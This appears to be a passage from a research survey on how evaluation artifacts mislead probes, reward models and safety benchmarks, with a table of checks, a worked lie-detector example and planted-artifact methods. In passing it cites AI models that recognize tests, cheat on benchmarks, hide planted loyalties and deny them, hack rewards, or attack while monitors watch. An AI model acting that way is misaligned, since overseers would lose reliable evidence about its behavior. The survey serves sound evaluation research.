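Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the contrast-consistent search (CCS) loss by tracking any yes/no feature of the question. Let $h$ be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and set the probe's outputs to $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The consistency term is then $[h - h]^2 = 0$, and the confidence term is zero because one of the two probabilities is zero, so the loss reaches its minimum of zero.

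The proof doesn't show that a linear probe will find such a feature, so Farquhar and colleagues tested that separately. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. Probes also picked up the opinion of a character called Alice when the prompt stated it. (They may have detected only whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer.)

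In another experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the probes predicted Alice's answer on those items, while the rest mostly gave the correct one. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, so comparing seeds exposed the ambiguity, but it couldn't show which group was tracking the truth. Agreement between seeds wouldn't show that the probes track the truth either, because they no longer split into two groups when Alice's opinion was explicit.

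*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) described the same ambiguity for probes trained with labels. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. Because the correct answer and the model's output matched on Alice's prompts, a probe trained on them could learn to track either one. In the middle layers, the probes usually kept tracking the correct answer on Bob's prompts. In later layers they sometimes followed the output, much as Jayabahu found.

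Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer whose above-chance performance on the training distribution is at least 95% of the best layer's. The rule needs only Alice's prompts, but the proof above still applies. It works to the extent that earlier layers favor truth over output, and a researcher has to learn whether they do from other models where the answers are known.

Their results are also a partial reply to Farquhar and colleagues, because contrast-consistent search rarely learned Bob's mistakes when its training data contained only Alice's prompts. The method's main advantage was supposed to be that it can use unlabeled data, but it was less accurate than the labeled probes. On Bob's harder questions, it recovered 54% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the data.

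In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with more methods and more realistic data. When the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two, probably because those features are less prominent to the model.

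They also used political statements labeled for both accuracy and political leaning, with no correlation between the two. When the prompt asked about accuracy, every method except ensembles that combined many directions gave answers that matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. One of the methods that failed was a probe trained with correct labels on easy number comparisons, so having some labels didn't prevent the error. Ensembles and mixtures of labeled and unlabeled training helped in some tests, but no method was reliable across all of them.

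## Which check detects which artifact

Most of the misleading scores in the earlier cases passed at least one check before another exposed them. The table below compares the standard checks against the nine classes of artifact, plus a model that recognizes the test. "Yes" means the check gives a warning whenever the artifact produces most of the score, provided the researcher runs it properly and has enough data. "No" means it gives no warning. The other cells list what the check needs to give a warning. Partial-input baselines count as trivial baselines here, and crossed tests include counter-correlated ones.

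| Artifact | Shuffled labels | Split audit | Trivial baseline | Input swapping | Held-out source | Crossed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance and selection | If each shuffle repeats the selection | No | No | If the edits change the right answer | If nobody used it to choose the probe | If the items are new |
| Leakage across splits | If it shuffles whole groups | If it uses the right groups | If it looks up the groups | If rewording hides the match | If no items carry over | If the items are new |
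| Base rate and metric | If the system's answers are constant | No | Yes | If the edits change the right answer | If the class balance changes | If each combination gets its own score |
| Surface cue | No | No | If it uses that cue | If the edits change only that cue | If the new source lacks the cue | If it crosses that cue |
| Source or generator signature | No | If it holds out whole sources | If word counts reveal the source | If one writer rewrites everything | If the new source is unrelated | If each source supplies both labels |
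| Ignored input | No | No | If it omits that part of the input | Yes | No | If that part decides the answer |
| Shared confound | No | No | If someone names the cue | If someone names the cue | No | If someone names the cue |
| Label aliasing | No | No | No | If the edits make the labels disagree | No | If the labels disagree on some items |
| Wrong label | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Recognized test | No | No | No | If the edits add or remove signs of a test | If it comes from real use | No |

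Only two cells in the table are an unqualified yes. Giving the same answer to every item shows how high a model can score on a metric without reading the items, as with F1 on R-Judge. Swapping the prompt shows whether a reward model uses the prompt.

Shuffling detects leakage only when whole groups change label together, as with the patients in the medical recordings. A split audit depends on someone thinking of the right groups. For example, comparing texts did not reveal that tool names predict the labels in AgentDojo-Traj. Holding out a source helps only if no similar source stays in training, a condition that AdvBench and HarmBench did not meet. A new source can also add a base-rate problem, as happened with the test set that was nearly all jailbreaks.

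Edits that change the right answer can expose a lucky probe because they create new test items, and luck on the old items doesn't carry over. A crossed test can expose ignored input if it pairs questions that have the same options but opposite answers, as Balepur and Rudinger did. It can also expose aliasing, as the rival trials did in Jayabahu's game. Edits can sometimes reveal that a model treats tests differently. For example, adding one line about a benchmark changed how often Claude Fable 5.2 cheated. None of the six checks detects wrong labels, because they all treat the given labels as correct, including the lie-detection labels that changed when GPT-5 reviewed them.

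### Every check on one dataset

Suppose a researcher has 100 honest and 100 dishonest responses. Every dishonest response follows system prompt A, which tells the model to mislead the user, and every honest one follows prompt B, which tells it to be helpful. The researcher trains a lie detector on half of the data and tests it on the other half, with 50 responses of each kind in each half. The detector learns only to recognize prompt A, but it still classifies all 100 test responses correctly.

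Deception probes can detect the instruction a model was given rather than whether it is lying. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes with different instructions, layers, datasets and ways of choosing tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer. In a more direct example from *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu inserted responses that stated no value, so none of them could be a lie, and probes still separated the deceptive instruction from the honest one.

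| Check | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 999 shuffles of the labels | p = 0.001 | Passes |
| Constant answer | 50% accuracy, against the detector's 100% | Passes |
| Split audit, holding out whole questions | Detector still gets 100% | Passes |
| New generator, same system prompts | Detector still gets 100% | Passes |
| Baseline that gets only the system prompt | 100% accuracy | Exposes the problem |
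| Crossed test | Detector gets 50%, AUROC 0.5 | Exposes the problem |
| Swapped system prompts | Detector gets 0%, AUROC 0 | Exposes the problem |

**Shuffling.** Only two of the roughly $10^{29}$ ways to assign 50 dishonest labels to 100 test items match the division by system prompt. So none of the 999 shuffles will match the real score, and the p-value is $1/1000 = 0.001$.

**Constant answer.** Always answering "dishonest" gives 50% accuracy and an F1 of 0.67, while the detector scores 100% and 1.

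**Split audit.** Holding out whole questions doesn't change the result, because both system prompts still appear in training. Holding out a system prompt is impossible, because without prompt A the training data would contain only honest responses. Being unable to hold out a prompt should worry the researcher, who could have noticed the problem earlier by counting the responses of each kind under each prompt.

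**New generator.** A detector that relies on the system prompt and ignores the responses will still get everything right if another language model writes the responses under the same two prompts. New system prompts would be a better test. A detector that had memorized the wording of prompt A would probably fail, though one that recognized any instruction to mislead would still pass.

**Prompt-only baseline.** The rule "dishonest if the prompt is A" scores 100% without using any responses, which proves that the dataset cannot validate a lie detector. The baseline doesn't show what the detector uses, because a perfect lie detector would also score 100% here.

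**Crossed test.** Now take 50 responses for each of the four combinations of prompt and honesty. The detector flags everything after prompt A, so it is right about the dishonest responses after A and the honest ones after B, and wrong about the other 100. If the researcher picks a dishonest and an honest response at random, the dishonest one gets the higher score a quarter of the time and the two tie half of the time. The AUROC is therefore

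$$\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 0.5.$$

**Swapped prompts.** Putting the honest responses after A and the dishonest ones after B makes the detector wrong every time.

An AUROC of 0 on the swapped data doesn't prove that a detector's scores are unrelated to honesty, though. Suppose another detector adds two points for prompt A and one point for a dishonest response. After the swap, honest responses score 2 and dishonest ones score 1, so its AUROC is also 0. Its AUROC on the crossed test is 0.75, and within either prompt it ranks every pair correctly. Researchers should therefore also compute the AUROC separately for each prompt, as von Klinski and colleagues did for each character.

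### Artifacts that no single check detects

Four rows of the table remain a problem even for a researcher who runs every check.

**Shared confounds that nobody has named.** Researchers can cross or edit a cue only if they already suspect it. Ravuru and Srivastava partly automate this step by having a language model propose patterns. Editing the patterns out of MultiNLI text confirmed that a BERT classifier relied on nine of ten and a RoBERTa classifier on six. The best available option is probably to combine such a search with edits and with test data that different people built in a different way. This would still miss any cue that the language model didn't propose or couldn't write as a short rule.

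A repair can also introduce a new confound. *ChainCheck* (2026) examines tests of whether a set of documents contains enough evidence to answer a question. Test makers create the negative items by editing the text to break a chain of evidence. The edits leave traces, so a model could score well by detecting them without following the chain. The same could happen in a crossed test where a language model rewrote only some of the items. Harmless rewrites of the other items would reduce the risk.

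To detect **label aliasing**, a researcher needs items on which the two labels disagree, such as labeled examples of deception. When none exist, researchers can instruct or train models to lie, but those lies may differ from the ones a model would tell unprompted. Researchers currently cannot validate a probe on a kind of deception they have not observed.

**Wrong labels.** Researchers can detect wrong labels using independent evidence, such as new annotators or items whose answers people can verify. If annotators relabel 100 random items and find no errors, the researcher can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%, because $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. Relabeling misses errors if both groups of annotators share a misconception. It also can't settle labels about what a model believes, because annotators can't look up a model's beliefs.

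**A model that recognizes the test.** If a model can always tell a test from real use, its test scores can't show how it behaves in real use. The most useful additional checks are records from deployment and edits that remove signs of testing. But the model may already have done harm by the time deployment records exist, and researchers can remove only the signs they know about.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) makes a similar point about test items that leak into training data. Checks can detect a leak but can't rule one out, so the paper favors preventive measures, such as keeping some test items private.

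### Measuring a check by planting artifacts

Passing a check is informative only if the check would probably have failed with an artifact present. Researchers can estimate how likely that is by planting an artifact of known strength in clean data, running the check many times and counting how often it fails. They should also run it with nothing planted, to measure false alarms.

Suppose a researcher adds a harmless word to some of 200 responses, in a pattern that partly predicts the label. The check is a baseline that predicts each label from whether the word is present. It gives a warning if the baseline gets at least 113 of the 200 labels right, a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate below 5%.

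| Accuracy of the planted word | Chance of a warning |
|---|---|
| 50% (no artifact) | 4% |
| 55% | 36% |
| 60% | 86% |
| 65% | Over 99% |

The check would detect the 55% cue just over a third of the time with 200 items and about 93% of the time with 1,000. A baseline that looked for a different word would not detect this cue at any sample size, so a sensitivity estimate applies only to the kind of artifact the researcher planted.

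Several recent projects measure their checks by planting a known artifact and counting how often the check detects it. *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for finding leakage in biomedical data, reports that its test detected planted leakage in all 50 simulations. With no leak, the test gave a false alarm in 8% of runs, not significantly above the intended 5%. The planted leak was fairly large, raising the performance score by about 0.2, and the test would detect weaker leaks less often, according to the paper.

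*Excess Separability* proposes a more informative experiment for benchmark contamination. It would train small models on test items repeated between 0 and 32 times, then find the fewest repetitions a probe can detect. The experiment has no results yet, but it addresses a weakness in published detection methods, which all scored within a few points of chance on existing models that saw the planted items once or twice. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) aims to calculate an audit's power in advance, so that users know how strongly a negative result counts against contamination.

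*SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for analyzing genetic sequences, uses both shuffled-label and planted-signal checks. If the tool misses a planted signal, its failure to find one in real data is little evidence that none exists. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies the planted-signal check to a language model's internals. Before relying on an estimate of how quickly performance degrades along a direction, it tested the estimator on planted directions with known exponents of 2 and 4, and got estimates of 2.00 and 4.00.

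Other projects have planted problems in rewards, test environments and models:

- *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds known biases to a reward, such as a preference for certain words or for self-praise.
- *Bad Genius* (2026) builds a document-search benchmark where features such as short filenames hint at which documents matter. Researchers can change the hints without changing the contents or the answers, and the benchmark includes placebo changes too.
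- Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country, that the models deny when asked. An auditing method can then get a score for how many it finds.
- *Probing the Probes* (2025) trains deliberately bad probes on features that merely accompany a concept. Any check that rates these as highly as good probes is not testing for the concept.

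Planted problems can be easier to find than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tests a system that withholds doubtful answers to database questions. The researchers planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each. Rule-based checks covered four kinds and caused the system to withhold every answer with those errors. It withheld 70% to 90% of the answers with the other kinds, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model itself had produced. The system also withheld between a third and two fifths of the correct answers chosen for planting when they contained no error, so it may hardly distinguish real mistakes from correct answers.

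Sheshadri and colleagues found that hidden behaviors were easier to detect when planted by training on synthetic documents than by training on demonstrations. Planting can also leave its own traces in a model. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested whether models believe false facts that researchers had trained into them. A probe might have detected traces of the artificial training documents rather than the falsehood, so the researchers also implanted true facts and confirmed that the probe classified them as true.

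An alternative is to use real defects, but someone has to find them first. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) scores an automated auditor on 12 defects that the makers of a science benchmark confirmed. Those defects were originally found during auditing, so the score is weak evidence of how well the auditor detects defects that are harder to find.

### How often benchmarks are checked

Nobody seems to have counted how many alignment evaluations use shuffled labels or trivial baselines, but two large reviews cover related practices. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, about 8% of them on alignment. Yu and colleagues reviewed only safety benchmarks.

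| Practice | Review | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | Bean and colleagues | 16.0% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | Bean and colleagues | 32.4% |
| Gives evidence that it measures what it claims to | Bean and colleagues | 53.4% |
| States which risks it leaves out | Yu and colleagues | 34% |
| Bases its definitions on an established framework, regulation or standard | Yu and colleagues | 38% |
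| Relies on fixed, predefined test data | Yu and colleagues | 89% |

These figures are approximate. When two of Bean and colleagues' reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and Yu and colleagues describe their own counts as indicative. The 53.4% also reflects a lenient standard, since it includes papers that only argue for their design. If only 16% of benchmarks use statistics to compare models, probably not many more test for artifacts. The checks in the table are at least easy to run afterwards on fixed data, as in the audits of R-Judge and TruthfulQA.

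### The case against long checklists

Requiring every check increases the risk of a false alarm. If a researcher runs ten independent checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Some checks may also be useless. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) examined 13 automatic checks for software builds. Only two reliably separated good builds from broken ones, and three never gave a warning. If 10% of builds were broken, even the best check would flag more good builds (4.3% of all builds) than broken ones (2.7%).

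A check can also correctly flag an artifact that doesn't account for the result. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) found a real statistical cue in synthetic training data, but the trained model showed no measurable sign of exploiting it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger studied LinuxArena, a test of monitors for agents that work on live software. Attacks used shorter commands than honest work did, and command length alone distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.910. But among runs with similar command lengths, a monitor's suspicion scores still had an AUROC of about 0.90, compared with 0.61 for length, so the scores must have depended on more than length.

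Removing a legitimate cue can do damage. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier work on two methods that made reward models less sensitive to length. Both methods lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response.

Some checks don't apply to every study. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes how models count the letters in words, argues against using control tasks because none of its training words appear in the test data, so a probe can't succeed by memorizing words. Bean and colleagues don't expect a benchmark to satisfy every item on their checklist, but they ask its makers to explain any they skip. Yu and colleagues rate their checklist items by effort and warn that uneven resources could worsen inequalities between research groups.

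The expense is mostly in labels and human judgment, not computing. Demirkiran and Ernstberger spent $3.41 on the 960 calls that tested their edits on Claude Haiku 4.5, and $0.48 on the same test with GPT-5.6 Luna. They didn't run a blinded human check that the edits had preserved the correct labels, which would have taken more work.

### The smallest useful sets

A short list should start with checks that need no new labels, then spend the labeling budget on the most plausible remaining artifact.

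| Evaluation | Check | New data and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Shuffled labels, repeating any selection | None |
| Probe | Word-count and prompt-only baselines | None |
| Probe | Crossed test of the most likely cue | About 100 labeled items |
| Reward model | Baseline that gets only the response | None |
| Reward model | Random and paraphrased prompts | Paraphrases, but no new ratings |
| Reward model | Edits to length or tone that keep the quality fixed | About 100 edited pairs and a human check |
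| Benchmark | Every constant answer, or an agent that does nothing | None |
| Benchmark | Lookup and partial-input baselines | None |
| Benchmark | Independent relabeling of a random sample | About 100 new labels |

For the invented lie detector, the crossed test needs only 50 honest responses after prompt A and 50 dishonest ones after prompt B, the two combinations missing from the existing test set. The combined set then has 100 honest and 100 dishonest responses, enough to measure an AUROC near chance to within about 0.08, or about 0.11 within a single prompt. If the training data already come from several sources, holding out each source in turn requires no new labels.

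Validating a reward model requires the prompt swaps as well as the response-only baseline, because only the swaps test the reward model itself. Developers who use scores to compare responses to different prompts also need human ratings on a common scale.

Evaluators should score constant answers on every metric a benchmark reports. On R-Judge, always answering "unsafe" does well on F1, while always answering "safe" gets perfect specificity. Evaluators should also check how invalid answers affect the scores. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found that the share of valid outputs on InjecAgent ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models, so it also computed each score twice, once counting every invalid output as safe and once as a successful attack.

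Benchmarks that grade longer work need to be tested with a fake answer as well as an empty one. *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks for agents, requires an empty submission to score near zero and a complete-looking submission with fabricated content to score clearly below real attempts. A convincing fake takes some effort to write, but unlike an empty submission, it tests whether the grader gives credit for work that only looks complete.
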